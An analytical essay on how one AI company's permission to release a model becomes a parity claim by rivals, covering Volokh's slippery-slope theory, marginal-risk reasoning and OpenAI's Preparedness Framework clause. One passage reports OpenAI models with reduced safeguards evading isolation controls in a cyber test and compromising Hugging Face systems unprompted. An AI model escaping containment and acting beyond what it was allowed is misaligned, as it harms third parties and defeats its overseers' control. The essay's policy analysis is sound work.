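# Equality slopes in AI releases: how permission for one party becomes a claim by others

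## What an equality slope is and how it works

An equality slope is a process in which allowing one party something makes it more likely that similar parties will get it too, because unequal treatment seems unfair. The idea comes from American legal scholarship. UCLA law professor Eugene Volokh described an "equality slippery slope" in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), which tries to explain how one legislative vote or court ruling can help bring about another that would have failed on its own. Similar arguments now come up in decisions about artificial intelligence, where a company that wants to release a model, or a government office that wants to use one, can point to somebody who has already done so.

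Volokh defines a slippery slope as a case where decision A, which a person may like or at least not mind, materially raises the chance that other people will bring about decision B, which that person opposes. B need not follow logically from A or be a larger version of it, but the person making the argument has to explain how A would lead to B. Slippery-slope arguments have a poor reputation partly because people often leave out that explanation. Equality is one of several routes from A to B that Volokh separates. In others, the first step makes the second cheaper, changes public attitudes or strengthens the side that wants to go further.

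The words "other people" matter a lot because, as Volokh argues, the people who approve A today are often not the people who will decide on B, or they will no longer be a majority when B comes up. A common reply to any slope argument is that if B is bad, we can refuse it when the time comes. The economists Rizzo and Whitman, in *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, call this the automaton objection, because the slope argument seems to treat future decision-makers as machines that cannot help doing the wrong thing. Volokh answers that this reply uses "we" for two different groups. Someone can trust themselves to draw a line between A and B and still doubt that everyone else will draw it in the same place.

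### The voucher example

Slopes of this kind depend on how people rank the options. Volokh starts with a case where a compromise is stable. Suppose 30% of voters want no police cameras on street corners, 40% want cameras without face recognition, and 30% want cameras with it. Suppose also that everyone likes a policy less the further it lies from their favourite, a pattern political scientists call single-peaked preferences. The 40% in the middle can vote with the supporters of face recognition to get the cameras, then vote with the opponents of cameras to keep face recognition out.

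It stops holding when enough people have multi-peaked preferences, meaning they prefer either extreme to the compromise between them. One example is "allow everyone or no one, but not only some". People often have this preference because they dislike unequal treatment.

Volokh's example is school vouchers. At first, the state pays only for public schools. Step A gives parents vouchers they can spend at private secular schools but not religious ones. Step B lets them spend the vouchers at any private school. Changing the law takes 55% of the vote. This threshold represents the two chambers, the executive signature and the general bias toward the status quo that slow real legislation. The voters fall into six groups.

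| Group | Share | Ranking, best to worst | Secular vouchers instead of none? | Add religious schools to secular vouchers? | All schools at once instead of none? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | none, secular only, all | no | no | no |
| 2 | 20% | none, all, secular only | no | yes | no |
| 3 | 20% | secular only, none, all | yes | no | no |
| 4 | 10% | secular only, all, none | yes | no | yes |
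| 5 | 10% | all, none, secular only | no | yes | yes |
| 6 | 30% | all, secular only, none | yes | yes | yes |
| Votes in favour | | | 60% | 60% | 50% |

If someone proposes vouchers for all private schools straight away, groups 4, 5 and 6 vote for them, but their 50% is too few to pass the proposal. If someone proposes secular vouchers first, groups 3, 4 and 6 pass them with 60%. A later proposal to include religious schools then also gets 60%, from groups 2, 5 and 6, so the law ends up covering all private schools, which a single vote could not have achieved.

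Nobody has changed their mind, but support rises from 50% in the single-step vote to 60% for the extension. The extension loses group 4 (10%), whose members like the secular scheme best and now have it. It gains group 2 (20%), whose members wanted no vouchers at all but would rather include religious schools than run a scheme that excludes them. The result depends on group 2's ranking. If its members instead had a single-peaked ranking (none, then secular only, then all), secular vouchers would still pass with 60%, but the extension would get 40% and fail, leaving the secular-only scheme the moderates wanted.

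Group 3 fares worst. Its members wanted secular vouchers and ranked total school choice last, but their votes for secular vouchers made total choice possible. If they had withheld their 20%, secular vouchers would have received only 40%, and they would have kept their second-best outcome. Volokh advises people in this position to ask, before voting for A, what fraction of B's current opponents will support B once A is law. If the fraction is large, they may do better to vote against A, even though they like it. He acknowledges a drawback, which he calls the slippery slope inefficiency. A first step that most people think is good policy can fail because a few swing voters fear the second.

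Half of the voters in this model prefer no vouchers to total choice, yet they cannot repeal the scheme once it is in place. The political theorist Andrew Lister (2006) explains in *The Deliberative Ethics of the Slippery Slope* that the mechanism needs some "stickiness", so that changing policy takes more than a bare majority. Repeal would draw groups 1, 2 and 3, which make up 50% of voters, five points short of the 55% required. If one point of support moved from group 6 to group 1, the law would go round in a circle under simple majority rule, with 59% voting for secular vouchers, 59% for adding religious schools, and 51% for repealing everything. Under the 55% rule it would stop at total choice. An equality slope therefore needs an obstacle to reversing decisions as well as a preference for fairness, and a body that can easily undo its last decision is less exposed to one.

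The group that decides the outcome can be small. In a parallel example with the same six rankings, Volokh notes that the slide would still happen if the groups' shares were 42, 2, 2, 0, 0 and 54%, so that 2% of voters decide the matter, though he finds that split less plausible than the one above. In the voucher case, only groups 2 and 5, which together make up 30%, care about treating secular and religious schools alike.

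Showing that A and B are different therefore does not settle much. A voter in group 2 may accept all the familiar grounds for treating religious schools differently when public money is at stake and still feel that the resemblance is too close to justify excluding those schools. Volokh asks whether other citizens, judges and legislators are likely to draw the line there. Answering that takes evidence about those people, and a good distinction helps only if it persuades them.

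### Slopes toward permission and slopes toward restriction

Volokh's voucher percentages are a simplified hypothetical, but he also gives a real example, assisted suicide. American law allowed dying patients on life support to hasten their deaths by having the equipment removed. Other dying patients then argued that it was wrong to deny them drugs to hasten their own deaths merely because no machine was keeping them alive. Two judges on a federal appeals court accepted this as a constitutional argument, and the Supreme Court rejected it. Dutch courts went further. They first declined to punish doctors who helped terminally ill patients to die, then dropped the requirement of terminal illness for patients in unbearable suffering, and then accepted mental suffering. In 1994 they applied the principle to a fifty-year-old woman whose pain came partly from the deaths of her two sons. The court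 thought that the suffering had to be irreversible, but that its source did not matter.

Volokh says only that equality-based slippage "seems to have happened" in the Netherlands, and he is right to be cautious, because a court could have reached the same result from the woman's suffering alone, without comparing her to anyone. Lister raises a more general difficulty in discussing the gradual loosening of American laws on sex. When one change follows another, the first did not necessarily cause the second, since a shift in public opinion could have produced both. Lister gives more weight to what later decision-makers cite. When the Supreme Court extended the right to use contraceptives from married to unmarried couples in 1972, it relied on its own 1965 decision for married couples, even though three of the judges in that case had explicitly denied that it had broader implications. Decision-makers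 may cite a precedent that did not influence them, but a citation is still better evidence than sequence alone, and AI companies and agencies leave this kind of evidence when they write down their reasons.

Equality arguments can spread restrictions as well as permissions. American free-speech law has exceptions for libel, false advertising, copyright and much else. Supporters of campus speech codes argued that powerful interests had won those exceptions for themselves, and that a Black student facing racist abuse had at least as strong a claim to protection. Others argued that if a state may ban obscenity, it may ban Nazi advocacy too. Volokh suggests that an observer might call this attitude a worthy love of consistency or an unworthy "censorship envy", but holds that it is real either way. American courts had resisted these particular arguments when Volokh wrote. Similarly, a company that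 has to follow a costly safety rule can invoke equal treatment to demand that its rivals follow it too.

### Levelling down

A demand for "all or none" can be met in two ways. The authorities can extend the permission to everyone, or they can take it away from the party that had it first, which is called levelling down. The term comes from moral philosophy, where it usually appears as part of an objection. Derek Parfit (1995), in *Equality or Priority?*, argued that people who believe inequality is bad in itself have to say that if the sighted lost their eyes, and the blind gained nothing by it, the world would be in one way better because it would be more equal. Many people find that absurd. Parfit pointed out that egalitarians can avoid this problem if they think equality matters only because of how we ought to treat people. On that view, those who are worse off may have a claim to be raised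 to the level of the rest but no claim that the rest be brought down.

The levelling-down objection is weaker against withdrawing a dangerous permission. Parfit's example works because nobody gains from the blinding. When a regulator withdraws one company's licence to sell something hazardous, the people exposed to the hazard gain, so levelling down may be the better policy for reasons other than equality.

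American courts accept levelling down as a remedy for discrimination. In Heckler v. Mathews (1984), a dispute over spousal benefits under the Social Security Act, the Supreme Court held that a right to equal treatment is not a right to the benefit itself. According to Justia's summary of the case, a court could remedy discrimination by withdrawing the benefit from the favoured class, even where the statute forbade extending it to the excluded class.

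Whether levelling down happens depends on who would vote for it. In the voucher example, a proposal to abolish the secular scheme would win only groups 1, 2 and 5, or 40% of the vote. Group 2 would like abolition best, but its members settle for extending vouchers because they consider both routes to equality equally fair. Extension has enough votes to pass, so the slide is toward more vouchers.

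With AI, technology can also prevent permission from being withdrawn. People can use a closed model only through its developer's service, so the developer can monitor its use, change it or withdraw it. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters, the numbers that determine the model's behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes open-weight releases as irreversible, which means that no later decision can take back the first party's permission in any useful sense.

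### Three grounds for asking for the same

Volokh did not study companies or government agencies, but remarks in the condensed version of the article, without elaborating, that much of the analysis may also apply to administrative and executive decisions. Applying it to companies needs some care, because a chief executive does not need permission from an electorate. Still, a release often needs approval from someone who can refuse it, such as a board, an internal safety committee or a regulator. Volokh thought equality slopes especially likely among judges, who have to give reasons and defend the distinctions they draw. An agency that must justify its decisions in writing is in much the same position, even where the law imposes no duty of equal treatment.

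A parity claim is an argument that a party should be allowed to do something because a similar party already does it. One request can easily contain several parity claims that rest on quite different grounds, as an invented case shows. Two companies, Alder and Birch, have closed models that are equally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. A regulator has licensed Alder to sell access to anyone, but lets Birch sell only to security firms whose identity it has checked. Birch asks for the same terms as Alder.

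Birch might argue that the two models can do the same things and so should face the same rules. This is a fairness claim, and it would hold even if Birch lost nothing from the difference. Birch might instead argue that its customers are leaving for Alder and that it can't afford to keep holding back. This is competitive matching, which means copying a rival's step because holding back would mean losing customers, money or influence. Or Birch might argue that any criminal who wants this kind of help can already get it from Alder, so opening Birch's model would make the world hardly more dangerous. This is an argument about marginal risk, and AI companies have written versions of it into their policies.

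Marginal risk is the risk that a system adds to what is already present from other available systems and tools. Absolute risk is the whole risk that the system poses, whatever others have released. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) explain in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that marginal risk is always measured against a baseline, which could be human performance on the same task, the state of the world in some earlier year, the company's own previous model, or a competitor's model. They think the general approach is sensible, partly because absolute risk is very hard to measure when catastrophes are rare. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) adds that the difference should be expressed as a quantity of harm, not a percentage, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

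Some older industries use absolute safety limits instead. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable and a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). A plant operator can't justify exceeding these limits by pointing to a more dangerous plant. Similarly, Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. European transport rules do use comparison, requiring a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. That comparison sets a minimum safety standard, whereas Birch would use comparison to justify doing less.

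In AI, such comparisons appear mostly in safety frameworks, which are companies' published policies on the tests and safeguards their most capable models need before further development or release. Safeguards are measures that limit the harm a model can do, such as training it to refuse certain requests, restricting who may use it, and guarding the files that contain its parameters. A typical framework names capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability beyond which a model needs stronger protection. At least 12 companies had published or announced a framework by November 2025, according to the second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, and many of the measures in them were voluntary.

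Companies included marginal risk in these documents early, and with good reason, since it makes little sense to restrict a model for providing information available in any library. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, considers frameworks especially valuable for risks where a new model is more than "a similarly effective alternative to existing tools". Under its framework of February 2025, for instance, Amazon assesses whether a model gives a material uplift beyond publicly available research and existing tools. Cases are harder when the existing tools include other companies' models. Of the thirteen organisations that Williams and colleagues found with published frameworks in October 2025, at least six referred, explicitly or implicitly, to marginal risk relative to competitors.

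Google DeepMind's framework shows how the justification can change from one version to the next. In February 2025 the company wrote that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations in the field adopted similar ones. A reader could take that as a point about fairness, cost or risk. In September 2025 the company dropped that sentence and wrote that it might adjust security levels where a model's capabilities did not differ meaningfully from those of publicly available models with weaker security. This argument is only about marginal risk.

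A marginal-risk claim can produce a slope even when no one appeals to fairness. Suppose ten companies release models one after another, and each release adds two expected deaths a year to the risk from the models already out. Each company can truthfully report that its own release adds two, but the total is twenty compared with a world without these models. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes this problem and finds that developers do not consistently state which baseline they use. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that the concept of marginal risk can "contribute to a slippery slope" as people come to accept progressively more dangerous models. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* suggests that if companies count the models they expect from competitors in the baseline, each may behave recklessly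 partly because it assumes that the others will.

In Volokh's scheme this is closer to what he calls a cost-lowering slope. If 18% of voters in the street camera example oppose the cameras only because of the price, they will support adding face recognition once the city has bought the cameras, because the money is already spent. Support for face recognition then rises from 42% to 60%. Alder's release has a similar effect on Birch's case. It has already removed much of the safety that a refusal would have protected, so even a regulator with no interest in treating companies alike may conclude that refusing Birch achieves little. Strictly, only the fairness ground produces an equality slope. The other two can look the same to an observer, because in all three the second company gets what the first one had.

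### Telling the grounds apart

It helps to ask whether the party would still want the permission if no rival had it, and whether it would be content if the rival lost it.

The questions rest on Parfit's distinction between comparative and non-comparative justice. Whether someone suffers a comparative injustice depends on how others fare, while a non-comparative injustice depends only on facts about that person. Parfit was writing about people and their welfare, but a company's complaint has the same structure. If the grievance is comparative, Birch answers no to the first question and yes to the second, because without Alder's licence it would have nothing to complain about, and revoking that licence would resolve the complaint. If Birch answers yes and then no, it wants the permission for its own sake, and revoking Alder's licence would only take away its best argument for getting it.

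The answers don't always reveal a competitive motive. An ambitious company would want the permission even more if no rival had it, so its answer to the first question reveals its motive. But a company that is only defending its sales may answer exactly as one with a fairness complaint would, since a rival's withdrawal also ends the commercial pressure. Marginal-risk claims cause a similar difficulty, because if Alder had never released anything, a sincere Birch would have to admit that its own release would add a great deal of risk. Changing the example a little further separates the three.

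| Change to the example | Fairness claim | Competitive matching | Marginal-risk claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder never had a licence | no claim | nothing to match, though Birch may want to be first | no claim |
| Alder loses its licence and shuts the model down | settled | pressure ends | claim ends |
| Alder loses its licence after thieves have copied the model | settled | depends on whether customers use the copies | claim stands |
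| Alder has a licence but has not released the model | claim stands | little pressure yet | no claim yet |
| Alder sells only to customers Birch does not serve | claim stands | no pressure | claim stands if attackers can get access |

The fairness argument depends on who has permission, the competition argument on where customers go, and the marginal-risk argument on what an attacker can obtain. These three conditions usually change together, so a single request can appeal to all three arguments. The informative cases are those where some of the conditions change and others don't.

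No company is likely to answer the two questions candidly, so in practice the evidence has to come from what the company does. Useful evidence includes whether it sought the permission before any rival had it, whether it proposed restraining the rival instead, and whether it dropped the request when the rival pulled back. Official reasons are weaker evidence, because a company could make a decision about money and still publish a document that mentions only risk. Williams and colleagues suggest that companies may worry about losing ground to less careful competitors, and observe that none of the safety frameworks explicitly states this concern.

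### Does competition explain it all?

A sceptic can object that competition explains all of this without a theory of slopes. Companies match their rivals' prices, features and delivery times because they lose business if they don't, without anyone appealing to fairness, and they match AI releases for the same reason. On this view, the talk of equal treatment and marginal risk is only an excuse, and an analyst who takes it seriously has mistaken it for the cause.

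The sceptic may well be right about many releases. But companies often need agreement from third parties who do not share their commercial interest. "We are losing customers to Alder" gives a regulator little reason to accept more danger to the public. "You allowed Alder to do exactly this" and "refusing us will not make anyone safer" are harder to answer. These arguments can persuade people who gain nothing from Birch's sales, and the theory is about those people. They are group 2 from the voucher example, who would have preferred that nobody had the permission but change sides once somebody does.

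Volokh's model of a nine-judge court shows how this could work in a small body. Suppose the regulator is a commission of nine, and four members want both companies free to sell. Three want neither to sell, but think licensing only one of two equal companies is the worst result. The last two trust only Alder, and want no licences if they can't license Alder alone. A proposal to license both at once fails by five votes to four. A proposal to license Alder passes by six to three, with support from the four who want both licensed and the two who trust only Alder. Birch then applies for the same terms and wins by seven to two. Birch's lost revenue plays no part in these votes. The two members who trusted only Alder end up with the outcome they liked least, as group 3 did. Five of the nine would now prefer no licences, so the result lasts only if at least one of them is unwilling to overturn a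 decision the commission has already made.

The reply has limits. Boards answer to shareholders, and lost sales alone may persuade them. Governments that see AI as a contest between nations may treat a company's competitive position as a public interest in its own right. Where a company needs no one's permission to release a model, competition is the simpler explanation. A rival that matches a step within days, before any regulator or board has heard an argument, has probably not gone down an equality slope.

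## OpenAI's clause on rivals that release without safeguards

A short section of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025) sets out when a competitor's conduct would allow the company to relax its own safety requirements. Most parties that claim parity have to persuade a regulator or some other outsider, but OpenAI would judge its own claim and act on it.

The framework covers severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability under it: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High threshold if it would significantly increase existing routes to severe harm, and the Critical threshold if it would open an unprecedented one. A High model needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release, and a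 Critical model needs them during development too. An internal Safety Advisory Group advises on whether the safeguards are good enough, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process.

### What OpenAI has to show

The clause covers a rival that develops or releases a High or Critical system without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI reasons that this could raise the risk already present in the world and limit how much its own safeguards can achieve. This argument is about marginal risk and doesn't appeal to fairness or mention lost customers. The clause is slightly broader than the argument requires, since a rival that has only developed a dangerous model has not yet given anyone else access to it. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the announcement published the same day, mentions only release.

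Before it changes anything, OpenAI has to "rigorously confirm" that a rival has released a model without safeguards. Outsiders can test how a public model responds to dangerous requests, but they see much less of how its developer monitors accounts or protects the model's parameters. Confirmation would probably be easiest when the rival has plainly done very little to make its model safe.

OpenAI must then assess that lowering its safeguards "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm" and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. To "avoid a race to the bottom on safety", it must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information that supports this claim. If all of this holds, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires in that one capability area. The thresholds don't change, so the model would still count as High or Critical.

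The clause sets no numerical threshold for "meaningfully" and assigns no outside body to check. The duty to acknowledge an adjustment is probably its most useful part, because OpenAI would have to disclose that it thinks a competitor has behaved dangerously, which would invite people to ask for the evidence.

OpenAI's ordinary review of a model's safeguards also takes rivals into account. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards are sufficient, it considers "the baseline risk from other deployments", meaning other companies' models that have crossed the thresholds and whatever the public knows about their safeguards. The framework doesn't require OpenAI to give public notice when it does this, or to keep its safeguards stronger than other companies'. It also doesn't say whether a high baseline should make the group more relaxed about one more model or more worried about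 the total risk.

### More protective than whom?

In the announcement, OpenAI promises to "still keep safeguards at a level more protective" but doesn't say more protective than what. The framework completes the phrase with "than the other AI developer", so the comparison is with the company whose weak safeguards prompted the adjustment, not with the rest of the industry.

An invented example shows how low that standard can be. Suppose Cedar, Elm and Willow sell equally capable models, and their safeguards stop 95%, 90% and 50% of misuse attempts. Cedar and Elm both have OpenAI's clause. Once they confirm what Willow has done, both could drop to 51% and still be more protective than Willow. If people make 1,000 misuse attempts on each model, the total that succeed would rise from 650 to 1,480, and the number that succeed on Cedar's model would rise from 50 to 490. If a fourth company then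 released an equally capable model that stopped only 20%, the minimum for Cedar and Elm would fall to 21%.

The condition is harder to check because no single percentage measures real safeguards. One company may refuse more requests while another is better at catching the users who get through, and each could believe it is the stricter of the two. Even one company's scores can be hard to compare over time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on a model released that September, warns that scores in older reports are generally not directly comparable with the new ones, because the company's policies, graders and test sets keep changing. Comparing scores with a rival's would be even harder. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an assessment on the AI Lab Watch blog, complains that the framework's sections on safeguards generally don't say what level of assurance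 they must provide, and concludes that it "isn't much of a commitment".

So the condition about overall risk is the main one that could stop Cedar and Elm from dropping to 51%. Whether it would stop them depends on what misusers do when a model refuses their requests.

| How misusers behave | Share who succeed when the firms stop 95, 90 and 50% | Share who succeed when they stop 51, 51 and 50% |
|---|---|---|
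| A third use each model and never switch | 22% | 49% |
| All go straight to Willow and try once | 50% | 50% |
| Each tries all three models in turn, with independent results | 57% | 87% |

If everyone who wants to do harm goes straight to Willow, relaxing the safeguards on Cedar and Elm makes no one less safe. If misusers stay with the model they know, relaxing them more than doubles the harm. In the last row, misusers switch freely between models, and Cedar and Elm still matter because they give misusers extra chances to succeed. All three models stop 43% of misusers under the old safeguards and 13% under the new ones. The clause is easiest to defend where Willow alone is enough for misusers to succeed, for instance because anyone can keep trying until it complies.

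### When small risks add up

The same question matters for a series of releases that each add a modest risk. Suppose that five AI systems each have an independent 2% chance of causing a disaster over some period. The chance that none of them does is 0.98 to the fifth power, or 90.4%, so the chance of at least one disaster is 9.6%. The first system adds 2 percentage points to that total. The fifth adds only 1.84, because in some of the cases where it would cause a disaster, another system has already caused one. The fifth system's developer could accurately report a smaller marginal risk than any earlier developer, even though the total risk is nearly five times what it was after the first release.

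Now suppose the 2% comes entirely from one group of attackers who will make a single attempt with whichever model is available. Four more models that are no better for the attack don't help them, so the total stays at 2%, and each later developer who reports no added risk is right.

A slope appears when the baseline moves. Suppose each company may raise the accepted level of risk by 10%, and the next company takes the new level as its starting point. After eight releases, the accepted level is about 2.14 times the original, even though no company raised it by more than 10%. If all eight had to stay within 10% of the original level, the accepted level could never exceed 1.1 times the original.

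The compounding requires each release to add some danger. If attackers substitute one model for another, a release no worse than those already available adds nothing, so there is no 10% increase to compound. Danger could still ratchet up under substitution, however. If each release were 10% more dangerous than the worst one before it, attackers who always choose the most dangerous model would end up with 2.14 times the original opportunities. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival helps, but it covers only safeguards. A much more capable model with slightly better safeguards could still be the more dangerous of the two, and then only the condition about overall risk would prevent its release.

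OpenAI uses fixed baselines elsewhere in the same framework. A model reaches the High threshold for biology if it gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021, and the High threshold for self-improvement refers to how OpenAI's researchers worked in 2024. Another company's release in 2026 changes neither comparison. The clause on rivals has no such date. It notes that a rival may have raised "the baseline risk" and has OpenAI assess whether its own adjustment would increase overall risk. The most natural reading is an increase from the level the rival has already created. A small change to the text, such as naming a year, would leave much less room for successive releases to ratchet up the risk.

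Substitution also applies only to some dangers. OpenAI plans for two: a malicious person who uses the model to cause harm, and a misaligned model that causes harm without anyone asking. A malicious person can go to another company. But the risk that OpenAI's own model breaks out of a test environment is no smaller because a competitor's model might do the same, and the two risks add up.

The danger from misaligned models has already produced an incident. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how the company's models, running with reduced safeguards in an internal cybersecurity test, got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being told to target it. The clause lets OpenAI adjust "the level of safeguards" in a capability area without distinguishing misalignment from misuse.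 As written, it could let OpenAI loosen protections against misaligned models based on an argument that works only for misuse.

### A race to the bottom?

Critics attacked the clause as soon as it appeared, as Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported for Fortune in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, said that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, thought the company was signalling that none of its safety promises were "carved in stone", and that competitive pressure governed its decisions. Other experts praised OpenAI for publishing the update and for defining its risk categories more clearly.

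The clause applies only if a rival releases a similar model without good safeguards, and a Critical model from OpenAI would still need safeguards of its own. The news coverage left out these conditions, which made the clause sound looser than it is. Goldman and Kahn reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one, whereas it had previously said it would release nothing above "medium risk".

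Marcus's complaint is harder to answer because it is about motive. He suspects that OpenAI is using a marginal-risk argument to justify competitive matching, and the conditions don't rule this out. A company losing customers to a careless rival would have a strong reason to find that the overall risk had not meaningfully increased, and OpenAI's own leadership decides whether it has.

Still, there is a good case for having such a clause. Once anyone can get a dangerous capability elsewhere without restrictions, one company's restrictions may not make anyone safer, and they hinder legitimate work. For example, security professionals often write a trial exploit to find out whether a flaw is real and how urgently it needs fixing. In OpenAI's tests, Astra, the model it released in September 2026, completes 2.4% of such tasks with its ordinary safeguards and 92% with the access given to vetted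 users of the Daybreak Blue programme. Restricting access this much is reasonable as long as attackers have nothing comparable. If they could all download an equally capable model with no safeguards, the restrictions would mostly hold back defenders who had not yet passed the vetting.

The clause might discourage careless releases. A company has less reason to cut its safeguards to win customers if it expects a large competitor to respond by cutting some of its own, and less still if that competitor has to announce why. A company under enough pressure may abandon its rules anyway, so it is better to write the conditions down beforehand than to change the rules quietly afterwards.

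These arguments support a narrower clause than the one OpenAI wrote. They apply only when the rival's model is as capable as OpenAI's, misusers can get hold of it, and the safeguard is meant to prevent misuse. The requirement that overall risk must not meaningfully increase could cover all three conditions if applied strictly, but the text leaves that to the people applying it.

Other companies apply the comparison to different decisions. Google DeepMind's comparison with publicly available models concerns security levels, which protect a model's parameters from theft. The argument is fairly convincing there, since a thief gains little by stealing a model when a similar one is already public. OpenAI says Meta's framework partly informed its five criteria for deciding which risks to track. One criterion is that the harm must be "net new", meaning that nobody could cause it at the same scale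 or cost with existing tools, and OpenAI again gives 2021 as an example date for those tools. This criterion can keep a risk off the list altogether, whereas OpenAI's clause on rivals lowers the protection against a risk that the company already accepts as serious. Anthropic has also tied some of its commitments to what competitors do.

### Has OpenAI used it?

OpenAI is not known to have invoked the clause. It would have to acknowledge an adjustment publicly, so the lack of any such statement is some evidence that it hasn't made one. Rivals' models may still have affected its decisions, since the Safety Advisory Group can consider them in its ordinary reviews without telling anyone.

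Astra provided the best opportunity to see how OpenAI treats its competitors. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI tightened security and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet the new standard. On 18 August, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training, on its latest models intended for release. The company was also holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. It estimated that expanded monitoring added roughly 20% to the cost of the monitored computing.

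OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed that Astra was the company's first Critical model. In tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks without human guidance. OpenAI still judged that Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of release. It released the model two days later, but at first limited the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group.

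The reasons OpenAI gave for the release were all about Astra and its protections. For example, it reported that Astra refused 91.5% of one set of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In the public summary of its safeguards report, OpenAI relies on refusals, monitoring, outside testing and restricted access. It does not argue there that competitors' models had already made the world more dangerous, or that their weaker safeguards entitled it to use weaker ones. The full internal report contains more, so a comparison with rivals could have played some part in the decision, but OpenAI did not use one to justify the release in public.

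OpenAI brought up competitors in August, when it explained why it was tightening its rules. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, on the urgency of preparing for "the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI". Pachocki saw the prospect of similar models elsewhere as a reason to do more.

The pauses delayed a major product, which is some evidence against Marcus's view that competitive pressure decides everything. But they barely tested the clause, because the condition that triggers it had probably not occurred. According to *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, an assessment by the analyst firm Futurum Group, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all decided to keep their most cyber-capable configurations out of general release and offer them through programmes for trusted users. OpenAI had already turned to limited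 release in June. Since its main rivals were taking similar precautions, OpenAI could not point to a careless competitor. The clause would face a harder test if a rival released a model as capable as Astra to everyone, with few safeguards, and then took OpenAI's customers.

### The clause in OpenAI's current rules

The clause appears to remain in force. OpenAI designated Astra as Critical under the April 2025 version of its framework, and its *Path to Astra* still linked to the announcement of that version. In 2025 the company had written that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level, but Astra reached that level first. Axios reported in August that a rewrite was under way. On 28 September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices. As far as is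 known, it has not published a replacement or said whether one would keep the clause on rivals.

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its obligations under California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. When it announced the document, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, so the new document did not repeal the clause.

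OpenAI also left the clause out of the new document's rules on accepting risk and choosing safeguards. Under those rules, if the risk remaining after safeguards is above an acceptable level, OpenAI does not deploy the model until it has added more safeguards. The rules also cover smaller disasters, starting from more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in a single incident. OpenAI can still consider information about rivals in its assessment, since it lists market analyses and "insights from other deployed models" among its sources. But a company that had lowered its safeguards under the 2025 clause would still have to show that the remaining risk was acceptable under the 2026 rules, and a competitor's worse record would not be enough.

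OpenAI has begun to ask for limits that would bind its competitors as well as itself. In its policy paper on cyber defence, it calls for "collective action among frontier labs" and government measures so that safety keeps pace with capabilities. A company that wanted only the freedom to relax its safeguards would have little reason to propose this. The proposal is equally consistent with worry about the danger and worry about being the only firm to pay for precautions, since common rules would help with both.

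## Anthropic's safety policy and its commitments about competitors

In September 2023 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, describes it as the first safety framework from any frontier AI developer. All three main versions of the policy deal with competitors. Under the first two, Anthropic could set aside its own strict rules if a rival was careless. Since February 2026 it has promised less to begin with, but it can be obliged to do more if a rival behaves well.

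### How the exception grew

The 2023 version of the policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". Its example was a clearly bad actor building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent unless somebody stopped it, in a case where AI would help stop it. A competitor that was merely less careful than Anthropic would not have qualified.

Under the second version of the policy, from October 2024, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic added that it would then invest significantly in making the case to the US government for regulation. OpenAI adopted its own clause on careless rivals six months later.

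Anthropic had put this exception in a footnote, and many readers paid more attention to the headline promise. As late as May 2025, Anthropic opened version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) by calling the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. That implied that Anthropic would pause whenever the safeguards weren't ready.

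Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that language. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For chemical and biological weapons, the company promises to keep protections at least as strong as its existing ones, which include automated filters on dangerous requests, vetting of users who need exemptions, and controls against theft of the model. Stronger measures now appear only as recommendations for the industry, including security at roughly Level 4 on a scale from the research organisation RAND, which is meant to stop even state-backed thieves.

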